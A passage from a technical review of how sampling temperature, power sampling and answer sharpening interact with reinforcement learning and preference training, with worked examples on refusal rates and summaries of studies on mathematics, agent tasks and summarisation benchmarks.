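On real models, lowering the per-token temperature and sharpening whole answers also often change results in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues tested five models, none trained specially for the experiment, on the mathematics problems of MATH500. Lowering the per-token temperature gave between about a third and seven-eighths of the improvement from their own whole-answer sampler.

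Mathematics problems have one right answer, so results on them are weak evidence about open-ended requests. Karan and Du also ran AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 general requests with those of GPT-4-turbo. For Qwen2.5-7B, low-temperature sampling cut the win rate from 7.1% to 5.3%, while power sampling raised it to 8.6%. Both methods raised the win rate for two other models. Karan and Du did not vary the temperature of their reinforcement-trained versions, so these figures don't show whether a gain from training survives a change in temperature.

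Ji and colleagues tested a reinforcement-trained model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, with a lower per-token temperature and with two samplers that approximate sharpening whole answers (power sampling). Its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 49.2% at the standard setting to 41.2% at a per-token temperature of 0.25, but was 49.4% and 50.2% with the power samplers. The base model scored 36.2% and 36.6% at the two temperatures, so the trained model's lead shrank from 13 points to under 5. The lead also shrank with the power samplers, to 7 points and just under 4, because they raised the base model's accuracy to 42.4% and 46.4% while barely changing the trained model's. The lead includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning done between the two models, and the reward was for correct mathematics rather than alignment.

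### When sharpening whole answers makes things worse

Sampling from the power distribution is not necessarily better than using per-token temperature. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of top-k and top-p that rescale probabilities once over whole texts instead of at each token. In most configurations, these did worse than the ordinary versions on Pythia, a family of open models.

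Yang, Sun and Ma (August 2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that sharpening can increase the total probability of correct answers and still lead to worse final answers. Suppose four different solutions, each with a probability of 10%, reach the correct result. One solution with a probability of 22% reaches a particular wrong result, and the remaining 38% is spread evenly over 38 solutions with different wrong results. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities shifts probability away from the scattered solutions, raising the correct result from 40% to 43% and the leading wrong result from 22% to 52%. A single sample is now right slightly more often, but a majority vote over many samples switches from right to wrong. Always choosing the most likely solution would also give the wrong result.

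Yang and colleagues used such votes in their experiment. They drew eight answers per problem at T = 1 from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, then weighted those answers as an exponent of 4 would, without drawing new samples from the power distribution. Compared with equal votes, the weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, which covered code, mathematics and physics. The largest loss was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for Nemotron-4B on competition mathematics. A single unweighted answer scored 21.5% there.

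The same exponent also has very different effects on different prompts. Yang and colleagues show that for α just above 1, the KL divergence between the sharpened and original distributions is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the answers' log-probabilities. An exponent that barely changes the distribution of answers to one prompt can concentrate the distribution for another on a single answer. Their remedy weights answers by likelihood rank and caps the bonus for the top-ranked answers, which cut the worst loss from 18.5 points to 1.

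A service that returns one sampled answer would not necessarily do worse with power sampling. The vote matters because it depends on which result is most common, and greedy decoding similarly depends on which option is most probable.

### What follows for refusals

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 40% of the time, always in the same words, and complies 60% of the time in six equally likely wordings. Sharpening whole answers favours the refusal, because each compliant wording has only a 10% probability. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the same pattern for correct answers, which can be the most likely single texts even when wrong answers are more likely in total. The refusal example is an inference from the mathematics, and how uniform real refusals are is an empirical question.

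What per-token temperature does depends on where the six compliant answers diverge:

| Compliant answers begin with | Refusals at T = 1 | Per-token, T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared token | 40% | 31% | 0% | 73% |
| Three different tokens | 40% | 57% | 100% | 73% |
| Six different tokens | 40% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

The whole answers have the same probabilities in every row. If all the compliant answers begin with "Sure", the decoder sharpens their combined probability at the first token, so low temperature favors compliance, whereas it favors the refusal if they diverge at that token. A stock refusal therefore doesn't guarantee safety at low temperature, and the number of distinct wordings isn't enough to predict the outcome without knowing where they branch.

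The covariance condition from the last section needs a matching change. To predict the effect of a small change in per-token temperature, one has to replace an answer's log-probability with

$$\sum_t \big(\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + H_t\big)$$

where H_t is the ordinary entropy of the model's choice at step t. Adding the entropy means that an answer isn't marked down for passing through steps where every option was unlikely. In the two-step example, A has the higher log-probability (−0.92 against −2.30) but the lower corrected score (−0.24 against 0.16), which correctly predicts that cooling each token will make it rarer.

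The guarantee that an ideally trained model never scores below its untrained version at the same temperature also fails for per-token decoding. Suppose that before training, a model gives a curt stock refusal 55% of the time. Its other answers all begin with "Let's" and consist of one harmful answer, given 10% of the time, and 35 safe and helpful replies, each given 1% of the time. The reward is 0 for the harmful answer, 0.5 for the refusal and 1 for a safe reply. Training multiplies the weights of these answers by 1, 2 and 4 respectively, as the optimal formula requires when exp(1/β) is 4.

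| Share of harmful answers | T = 1 | Per-token, T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| After training | 4% | 10% | 100% |

Training has made "Let's" the more likely opening because many good replies begin that way. But if those replies all diverge at the next token, the harmful continuation is still the most probable one, and greedy decoding always picks it. Real replies share many early tokens, so such a complete reversal is unlikely. But the example shows that a gain measured on sampled answers is not guaranteed to carry over to greedy decoding, even if the training is perfect.

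## Whether reinforcement learning does more than sharpen the base model

The worked examples so far used invented probabilities. In a real model, how a gain responds to temperature depends largely on whether reinforcement learning changed which answers are most likely or only raised the probability of answers that were already likely. Researchers call the latter sharpening.

Suppose training only doubled every token score, which is the same as running the untrained model at half the temperature. Suppose also that the untrained model opened its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time.

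| Refusals | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.0% | 69.2% | 100% |
| Trained model | 69.2% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Gain | 9.2 points | 14.3 points | 0 points |

The untrained model at T = 0.5 behaves exactly like the trained model at T = 1, so lowering the temperature would have produced the same result as the training. The gain from training is larger at T = 0.5 than at T = 1, but it disappears under greedy decoding (T = 0). The trained model's refusal rate only rises as the temperature falls, so someone who looked at that rate alone would not notice that the gain had disappeared. If "Sure" had been the more likely opening, both models would help every time at T = 0.

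### A definition of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the word for any process that tilts a model towards answers it is more certain of, where the measure of certainty comes from the model itself and not from outside feedback. Their main measure is the log-probability of the whole answer. Write y*(x) for the answer to prompt x that the base model finds most likely. A new model π̂ is then (ε, δ)-sharpened relative to the base model if

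$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1-\delta\,\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the new model must give the base model's most likely answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. The definition doesn't require that answer to be good. Sharpening helps only where more likely answers also tend to be better, which is the covariance condition again.

The definition of sharpening concerns whole answers, and Huang and colleagues treat greedy decoding and low per-token temperatures as rough substitutes for it. Finding the most likely whole answer can be computationally intractable, and greedy decoding often misses it. However, they prove that greedy decoding always finds an answer that holds more than half of the total probability, because each token leading to that answer must also have a probability above one half and is therefore the most likely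 choice at its step.

Sharpening whole answers can therefore change what greedy decoding produces, even though it doesn't change how the model ranks complete answers. In the two-step example from the last section, greedy decoding chose opening B, but squaring the probabilities of the whole answers raised A's probability to 73%, so greedy decoding of the sharpened model would choose A.

### Comparing greedy answers before and after training

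Changing the temperature divides all the token scores by the same positive number, which never changes their order, so a model's greedy answer stays the same. If a model's greedy answers improve during training, the training did something that no change of per-token temperature could have done.

The test can't rule out sharpening of whole answers, as the example with A and B shows. It can also miss learning when the model's greedy answers stay the same, because training can raise the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 30% without making it the most likely one.

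Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, applied the test to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that had already been through instruction tuning. They trained it for 100 steps on the MATH problems with GRPO, an algorithm that compares the rollouts for a prompt with one another, and rewarded only correct final answers. They used no KL penalty. On 512 problems held out from training, the copies from before and after scored as follows:

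| Accuracy | T = 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8% | 51.2% |
| After training | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| Gain | 32.5 points | 22.1 points |

About two-thirds of the gain survives greedy decoding. If training had only changed the per-token temperature, none of it would have. The gain shrinks mainly because the untrained model scores 8 points higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. The trained model scores 2 points lower, but that difference could easily be chance, since the test used one greedy answer to each of 512 problems.

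Gains on sampled answers can also appear before gains on greedy ones. Lin and colleagues found six directions in weight space to which the untrained model's output was especially sensitive. Movement along these directions accounted for most of the growth in answer length. They then built a model that left out this movement and kept the other weight changes. With the changes from the first 20 steps, the model gained 7.5 points at T = 1 but lost 1.4 points under greedy decoding. With those from all 100 steps, it gained 13.5 points at T = 1 and 4.7 points under greedy decoding. A developer who stopped early and measured only sampled answers would have reported a gain that did not yet appear under greedy decoding.

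### Matching the entropy by temperature

Training also made the full model less random, lowering the average entropy of its token choices on a fixed set of texts by 19%. To bring entropy back to at least its original value, Lin and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature to 1.20. At that temperature, it still led the untrained model at T = 1 by 32.2 points, compared with 32.5 when both ran at T = 1. If the gain had come from reduced randomness, raising the temperature should have removed it.

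Average entropy per token can miss sharpening of final answers, however, as another of their experiments shows. They trained a separate copy of the model to agree with the untrained model's most common answer to each problem, which was right about 63% of the time. This reward encourages sharper final answers but carries no outside information about which ones are correct. By step 100, the copy had become so fixed on certain wrong answers that its chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts was 4.9 points below the untrained model's. Its average entropy had hardly changed, because only a few token choices determine the answer, and thousands of routine tokens dilute them in the average.

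The same copy had gained 12.9 points under greedy decoding by step 40. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can therefore raise its greedy accuracy, so a gain on the greedy test does not prove that a reward taught the model something.

Better evidence against sharpening comes from 121 problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong but at least one of its 32 samples was right. Raising the probabilities of final answers to a power would have made the common wrong answer even more common. Training on correct answers instead cut the wrong answer's frequency from 28% to 11% and raised accuracy by 50 points.

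Individual correct solutions could still have been more probable than individual wrong ones before training, even though wrong results were more common in total. Lin and colleagues also looked at pairs of solutions to the same problem in which the untrained model assigned the wrong one a higher probability. Sharpening would have favoured the wrong solution, but training raised the probability of the correct one by more in 84% of these pairs, and in 65% on an independent set of samples.

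These results come from a single training run of one very small model on mathematics, and the share of the gain due to sharpening depends heavily on how it is measured. The model without the six sensitive directions gained 13.5 points at T = 1. Sharpening accounts for 1.6 of those points by the temperature method, but 10.2 if one assumes that the whole fall in the entropy of final answers is sharpening. Lin and colleagues consider the higher estimate too high because it implies an increase in common wrong answers that they did not observe.

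### Training a model only to sharpen

A more direct approach is to train one copy of a model to sharpen its output distribution and another to answer correctly. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, did this with three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning code, but rewarded one for correct answers to mathematics problems and the other with the log-probability of its answer under the original model. They also tried to sharpen the original model without training, by sampling from the power distribution with an exponent of 4 and by beam search, which keeps the four most likely partial answers at each step. They sampled from the trained models at T = 1.

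| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| Power sampling | 65.8% | 46.3% | 27.6% | 6.9% |
| Beam search | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| Trained to sharpen, stopped early | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% | 13.6% |
| Trained to sharpen, to the end | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
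| Trained to be correct, to the end | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% | 16.6% |

On MATH500, sharpening the original Qwen2.5-3B matches or beats training it on correct answers. On AIME and HMMT, two harder competitions, training on correct answers does clearly better. This fits the idea that sharpening helps only where the model already leans towards the right answer.

The models trained to sharpen collapsed because they learned to stop too soon. Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability, so the reward favours short answers. When Mittal and colleagues trained on answers of a fixed length, Qwen2.5-3B's final score was 60.0% instead of 19.6%. The training reward had risen steadily throughout the failed runs, which means the optimiser was working properly and the objective was bad.

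The power sampler's results at an exponent of 1 weaken the comparison with power sampling. At that exponent, the power distribution is the model's own distribution, so the sampler should have matched ordinary sampling from the original model. Instead, it scored 47.7% against 58.3% for ordinary sampling on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-3B, and 22.4% against 29.5% on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B. The sampler itself apparently lowers scores, which may explain some of its shortfall on the hard problems. The early-stopped models don't depend on this sampler, and they also scored below the models trained to be correct, though on AIME 2025 the gap was only half a point when both stopped early.

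### The dispute over coverage

Most of the argument about sharpening concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k is large, pass@k measures coverage, or how many problems a model can solve at all. Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do and adds little or nothing to its coverage. According to Lin and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning when k is large. By contrast, Wen and colleagues found that gains persisted at large k when a judge model checked the reasoning as well as the final answer, so that lucky guesses did not count. The ProRL project also reported persistent gains after much longer training on a wider range of tasks.

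Even if the sceptics are entirely right about coverage, the gain could still survive greedy decoding. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from 20% to 80%, the model can't solve anything new, but greedy decoding is now likely to find the correct answer. The gain in a greedy deployment depends on whether training changes which answer is most probable.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt format that turns off its usual long thinking before answering. In that format, training raised accuracy on the harder problems from 26% to 63%. With thinking on, the untrained model already reached 61% and the trained one 69%. Coverage at 256 attempts rose from 89.6% to 92.8% with thinking off, but only from 92.8% to 93.2% with it on. Much of the apparent learning was therefore a return to the long thinking that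 the prompt had turned off.

Moving the weights along a single direction brought back some of the habit without any rewards, and raised accuracy on held-out problems by 13.8 points. The direction came from the untrained model's own ungraded answers, and the distance came from a trained copy. Releasing a habit differs from lowering the temperature, and it can improve greedy answers too. A model given only the training changes along the six sensitive directions, from all 100 steps, gained 20.2 points at T = 1 and 8.6 under greedy decoding, while its average entropy rose slightly. A comparison with the untrained model at T = 0 should therefore also use a prompt that suits that model, or the gain from training will look too large.

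*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined the coverage question on agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and acts over several turns. Training might matter more on these tasks because such behaviour is rarer in the text base models learn from. The paper compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their released, post-trained versions on three benchmarks, with up to 128 attempts per task. The base models got a simple system prompt and more lenient software for reading their tool calls.

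Post-trained models did better on a single attempt, but base models often overtook them as the attempts added up. The effect was strongest in Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Its base version solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and its post-trained version 56%. The tasks had moved to the extremes:

| WebShop tasks, 128 attempts each | Base model | Post-trained model |
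|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Tasks at either extreme leave little for further attempts to change. To put a number on this, Oh and colleagues define the scalability of a model over K attempts as

$$S(K) = \frac{c_K - \bar{c}}{1 - c_1}$$

where c_k is pass@k and c̄ is the average of c_1 to c_(K−1). Scalability is high when many tasks fail at first and succeed after several retries. The "sharpening tax" is the base model's scalability minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. A positive tax doesn't always mean lost coverage, because it also arises when a trained model solves the same tasks in fewer attempts.

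A model that solves a task in all 128 attempts at T = 1 puts nearly all of its probability on successful attempts, so lowering the temperature will probably not hurt it on that task. A task that it never solves at T = 1 will probably stay unsolved at a lower temperature. Raising the temperature is only a partial remedy, because Oh and colleagues found that it improved coverage but lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

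The 14 comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the base and post-trained models ran with different prompts and the companies have not disclosed their full training recipes, which may include supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Oh and colleagues also used a known recipe, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on two small puzzle games. On Sokoban, single-attempt success rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while coverage at 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. On FrozenLake, success rose from 26.3% to 63.7% and coverage fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. These runs show that PPO can reduce the range of problems a model solves, at least when the task is narrow and the sampling temperature is fixed.

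Reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though. Mittal and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B on correct answers raised the share of AIME 2024 problems it solved within 16 attempts from 45.6% to 66.7%. The base model might still catch up if given more attempts, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that training only improves reliability at the expense of coverage.

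### Preference training as a lower temperature

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics and agent tasks, where a program can check whether the model succeeded. Training for refusal and honesty usually relies on rewards learned from people's preferences. For that kind of training, the idea that it resembles lowering the temperature is older, and the evidence is less direct.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that RLHF models had higher gender-bias scores than context-distilled models, which had learned to behave as if an assistant-like prompt were always present. The RLHF models behaved much like context-distilled models run at a temperature of about 0.6. The paper attributes this to RLHF lowering the entropy of a model's output. The bias score grows roughly in proportion to 1/T, so a more confident model gets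 a higher score even if the order of its preferences hasn't changed. Larger models had also undergone more RLHF, which may be why bias appeared to grow with model size.

Calibration results supported the same conclusion. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. In 2022, an RLHF model trained by the same recipe looked badly calibrated at T = 1, although the language models it came from had been well calibrated on suitably worded questions. Raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. With two options, that change lowers a confidence of 95% to 76%.

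Both findings are consistent with preference training being equivalent to lowering the model's temperature, but they don't establish that it is. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks its options. A temperature of 2.5 can therefore correct a model's overconfidence whether or not training changed which option it ranks first. Distinguishing these two cases requires comparing the model's top choices before and after training.

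*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 in seven aligned models. Greedy decoding usually scored higher. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, solved 58.5% of the HumanEval programming problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. The exception was AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, on which most of the models did slightly better with sampling. This main comparison did not include versions of the models from before alignment, so it does not measure the gains from alignment. It does show that alignment had not sharpened these models so much that temperature no longer affected their scores.

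Song and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct further trained with DPO and five related methods. Scores varied less between sampled runs on four of the six benchmarks, as one would expect from sharpening. These methods learn from stored pairs of answers, so the result is evidence about preference training in general more than about reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts.

For refusals, the greedy test would have to be applied to each prompt separately. If the untrained model helps with a harmful request under greedy decoding and the trained model refuses, no per-token temperature could have produced that change, and the gain on that prompt survives at T = 0. If the untrained model already refuses under greedy decoding, training can raise its refusal rate at T = 1 from 65% to 95% and still add nothing at T = 0. How much of the overall gain survives therefore depends on how many prompts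 are of each kind, which can't be determined from an average refusal rate at T = 1.

Preference training may produce fewer reversals than the mathematics runs. Lin and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held the model to its old preferences, whereas RLHF normally includes one. Preference-trained models also still rank the rejected answer above the preferred one in many stored pairs, as an earlier section described. Those pairs cover general preferences, not refusals in particular, but if they are representative, a fair part of the gain on sampled answers would come without changing the greedy answer.

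## Reward scores and win rates measured across temperatures

Six studies published between 2023 and 2026 trained models on preferences and then ran them at several temperatures. They scored the answers with a reward model or by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another answer. A win rate against a fixed answer, such as a human-written summary, tracks the model's own performance, while one against a rival model running at the same temperature shows only which of the two is ahead. The tasks were writing summaries, chatting and following instructions, so the results bear only indirectly on refusal and honesty. No model had more than about 8 billion parameters.

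### PPO and DPO on summaries

The paper that introduced DPO includes an early and influential temperature sweep. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They applied PPO and DPO separately to the same copy of GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They then sampled summaries at temperatures from 0 to 1, and GPT-4 compared each with the human-written summary of the same post.

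At T = 0, DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons. PPO's best result was 57%, also at T = 0. PPO got much worse as the temperature rose, and at high temperatures it could do no better than base GPT-J, which had been trained on neither example summaries nor preferences. DPO was much less sensitive to temperature.

Rafailov and colleagues also used greedy PPO as the opponent and had both GPT-4 and people judge. GPT-4 worked with two prompts, a simple one and one that also asked for a concise summary. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won:

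| Model compared with greedy PPO | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, T = 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Reference policy, T = 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, T = 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Both summaries in the bottom row come from the same PPO model, so only the temperature differs. People chose the one sampled at T = 1 only 17% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6 points under the Bradley–Terry model. With 199 human responses, that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

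The reference policy did better against greedy PPO than PPO at T = 1 did. Converted to Bradley–Terry scores, the human figures imply that the reference policy at T = 0.25 would beat PPO at T = 1 in about 79% of comparisons. So sampling from the PPO model at T = 1 probably produced worse summaries than sampling at a low temperature from the model before reinforcement learning. PPO could still have a gain at T = 1, because the reference policy might also do badly at that temperature.

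PPO did worst at T = 1, which is odd because it trains on sampled answers. Part of the explanation may be the many unlikely tokens available at each step. Suppose one good token has a probability of 98% and 100 bad tokens share the remaining 2% equally. A 30-token summary sampled at T = 1 then has a 45% chance of containing at least one bad token. At T = 0.5 the chance is about 0.01%, because each probability is squared before rescaling, which shrinks the tiny ones by a far larger factor. Lowering the temperature also removes bad tokens from the reference policy's summaries, so a trained model's higher win rate at low temperature can come from cleaner text rather than from its training on preferences.

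Greedy decoding also did better on text unlike the training data. Rafailov and colleagues ran the two trained models on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, again comparing their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 36% of comparisons at T = 0 and 31% at T = 0.25, while PPO won 26% and 23%. On dialogue, they tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat base Pythia-2.8B, so there was no gain to track across temperatures.

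*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary DPO on the same task, from the same starting model. GPT-4 compared the generated summaries with the preferred summaries from the dataset. DPO's win rate fell to 25% at T = 1, while the paper's own variant won 54% at that temperature and stayed above 50% at all the others. The variant raises β for batches of pairs that the model already separates easily, which makes the updates more conservative. It also leaves out a fifth of the pairs, mostly those with unusual reward gaps.

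The same judge compared both models at T = 1 against the same kind of answer, so the 29-point difference between them almost certainly comes from training. How well a DPO model tolerates a high temperature therefore depends on how it was trained, even with the same data and starting model.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Rafailov and colleagues called DPO robust in comparison with PPO, which Wu and colleagues did not include among their baselines, so DPO could fall to 25% and still hold up better than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues also used a β of 0.5 on this task, while Wu and colleagues used 0.1 by default. In the idealised theory, a smaller β usually leaves less randomness for temperature to act on, which should make DPO less sensitive to temperature. The smaller β would therefore explain the worse result only if the real training departed from the theory, for example by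 moving probability onto text unlike either answer in the stored pairs.

The judge's instructions also differed, because Wu and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to value conciseness. But when Rafailov and colleagues switched between their two prompts, win rates against greedy PPO changed by only 7 points for DPO and 1 point for PPO at T = 1. The effect of the prompt is probably too small to explain a fall to 25%.

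### Whether PPO gets worse as the temperature falls

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that PPO shows the opposite pattern, deteriorating as the temperature falls, while DPO improves. They say the likely reason is that PPO trained at T = 1. They trained Pythia-1B on TL;DR with PPO, DPO and their own method, DRPO, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the methods' summaries with one another at T = 1, 0.75 and 0.25.

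These win rates can't show that PPO's summaries got worse. If q(T) is the quality of a method's summaries at temperature T, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$\Pr(\text{PPO beats DPO at } T) = \sigma\big(q_{\text{PPO}}(T) - q_{\text{DPO}}(T)\big)$$

Adding the same amount to both qualities leaves the win rate unchanged. Here is an invented case in which both methods improve:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.25 |
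|---|---|---|
| Quality of PPO's summaries | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality of DPO's summaries | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| PPO's win rate against DPO | 62% | 38% |

PPO's summaries improved by half a point, but its win rate against DPO dropped by 24 points because DPO's summaries improved more. An observer would conclude from the same data that DPO improved and PPO got worse. Testing whether PPO itself gets worse requires comparing PPO at T = 0.25 with PPO at T = 1, or comparing both with the same human-written summaries. Rafailov and colleagues made both kinds of comparison with a different PPO model, which did much better at T = 0.

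Even if this PPO model got worse at low temperature, training at T = 1 would not be the obvious cause. PPO always learns from sampled rollouts, including in the experiment where greedy decoding worked best. DRPO also samples two or three answers per prompt from the current model during training, and on TL;DR it stayed ahead of PPO and DPO at all three temperatures. This is weak evidence, because DRPO's lead is also only relative to the other methods, but it doesn't suggest that learning from samples makes a model unsuited to low temperatures.

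A flawed reward could produce the same pattern. When Xu and colleagues used PPO with an overconfident reward model to train a dialogue model, the dialogue model collapsed into repeating tokens that the reward model scored highly. They chose gentler settings to avoid this. A milder version of the fault could be hard to notice at T = 1 and become more visible as the temperature falls.

The judge's instructions may also affect the result. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to prefer the shorter summary if it was clear and kept the main idea. One PPO summary they print copies three sentences almost word for word from a post about smoking, and the judge preferred DRPO's single sentence. If PPO copies more at low temperature, its summaries would lose more comparisons because of their length. Nobody has tested this explanation or the one about the reward.

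Xu and colleagues report PPO's decline only for summaries. In the dialogue tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the methods ranked in roughly the same order at all three temperatures, with PPO last.

### Chat models that do best at a middling temperature

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) reports PPO win rates at four temperatures on larger models. The experiments used two model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters and single-turn conversations from HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. PPO's win rate was 67.7% at T = 0.3, 68.5% at T = 0.5, 66.9% at T = 0.7 and 64.0% at T = 0.9. DPO's was about three points lower at each temperature, at 64.9%, 65.5%, 63.8% and 61.2%.

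PPO's lead over DPO stayed between 2.8 and 3.1 points at all the temperatures tested. That differs from the summarisation results, in which PPO was much more sensitive to temperature than DPO, although Abas and colleagues did not test temperatures as low as 0 or as high as 1. Their own method, TUR-DPO, gives less weight to preference pairs whose reasoning looks unreliable. It lost 2.8 points between T = 0.5 and T = 0.9, compared with 4.5 for PPO, so PPO was slightly ahead of it at T = 0.5 and slightly behind at T = 0.9.

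With a test set of 2,000 conversations, chance can move a win rate near 67% by about 2 points in either direction. The 0.8-point difference between PPO's results at T = 0.3 and T = 0.5 could easily be chance, so these figures don't establish a best temperature. The 4.5-point drop between T = 0.5 and T = 0.9 is less likely to be chance.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, found a clearer peak. They trained Open-LLaMA-3B on the helpfulness part of HH with DPO and three related methods, then scored its answers at T = 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 using UltraRM-13B, a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. All the methods scored highest at T = 0.7, and most scored considerably lower at the other three settings. RSO, which runs DPO on pairs selected with the help of a learned reward model, did about as well at T = 1 as at T = 0.7.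 With only four settings tested, the true peak could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

UltraRM-13B had also labelled the answer pairs used for training, so the drop in scores below T = 0.7 can't come from a mismatch between the preferences the models learned and those used to score them. The covariance formula allows such a drop when the policy's most likely answers are not the better ones.

The ranking of methods also depended somewhat on temperature. At lower temperatures, RSO's advantage over plain DPO became less clear, but repeated rounds of DPO with newly labelled answers had a larger advantage over a multi-step version of RSO. A developer who compared these methods at one temperature could overestimate or underestimate the difference at another.

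### The lead of one reinforcement-trained model over another

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares two algorithms that, unlike DPO, learn from fresh rollouts. GRPO converts the rewards for a prompt's rollouts into standard scores. GOPO uses only the order of the rewards. With eight rollouts, the best gets +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them.

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on TL;DR and on UltraChat, a set of general conversations. At the same points in training, both versions answered the same prompts at T = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. GPT-5 picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the majority decided the comparison.

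At the last checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rates at the three temperatures, from lowest to highest, were 58%, 54% and 56% on TL;DR and 59%, 56% and 56% on UltraChat. Across all checkpoints and all six combinations of model and task, its win rates averaged 54.5%, 53.7% and 53.4%. This small average lead shrinks by only about a point as the temperature rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

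Part of that lead may reflect faster training. GOPO's updates are larger with so few rollouts per prompt, and its models move away from the reference policy sooner. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and at that point its win rate against the final GRPO model was only 50% to 53%. Its advantage across temperatures may therefore come from being further along in training.

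### Sorting the results by what they measure

The table lists the results on level first, then the leads over rival methods, then the one comparison with a reference policy that has human judgements. Percentages are win rates. The GOPO figures are averages over the checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Trained model and task | Judge and comparison answer | Result | What it measures |
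|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO, GPT-J, TL;DR | GPT-4, human-written summary | 61% at T = 0 | Level |
| Rafailov and colleagues | PPO, GPT-J, TL;DR | GPT-4, human-written summary | 57% at T = 0, falling to the level of base GPT-J | Level, with a hint about gain |
| Rafailov and colleagues | PPO, GPT-J, TL;DR | People, the same model's greedy summary | 17% at T = 1 | Change in level |
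| Wu and colleagues | DPO, GPT-J, TL;DR | GPT-4, preferred summary | 25% at T = 1 | Level |
| Wu and colleagues | β-DPO, GPT-J, TL;DR | GPT-4, preferred summary | 54% at T = 1 | Level |
| Abas and colleagues | DPO, 7–8B models, HH | Model as judge, common baseline | 64.9%, 65.5%, 63.8%, 61.2% at T = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | Level |
| Abas and colleagues | PPO, 7–8B models, HH | Model as judge, common baseline | 67.7%, 68.5%, 66.9%, 64.0% at the same temperatures | Level |
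| Abas and colleagues | TUR-DPO, 7–8B models, HH | Model as judge, common baseline | 67.3%, 67.9%, 66.8%, 65.1% at the same temperatures | Level |
| Xiong and colleagues | DPO and relatives, Open-LLaMA-3B, HH | UltraRM-13B reward, no comparison answer | Highest at T = 0.7 of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 | Level |
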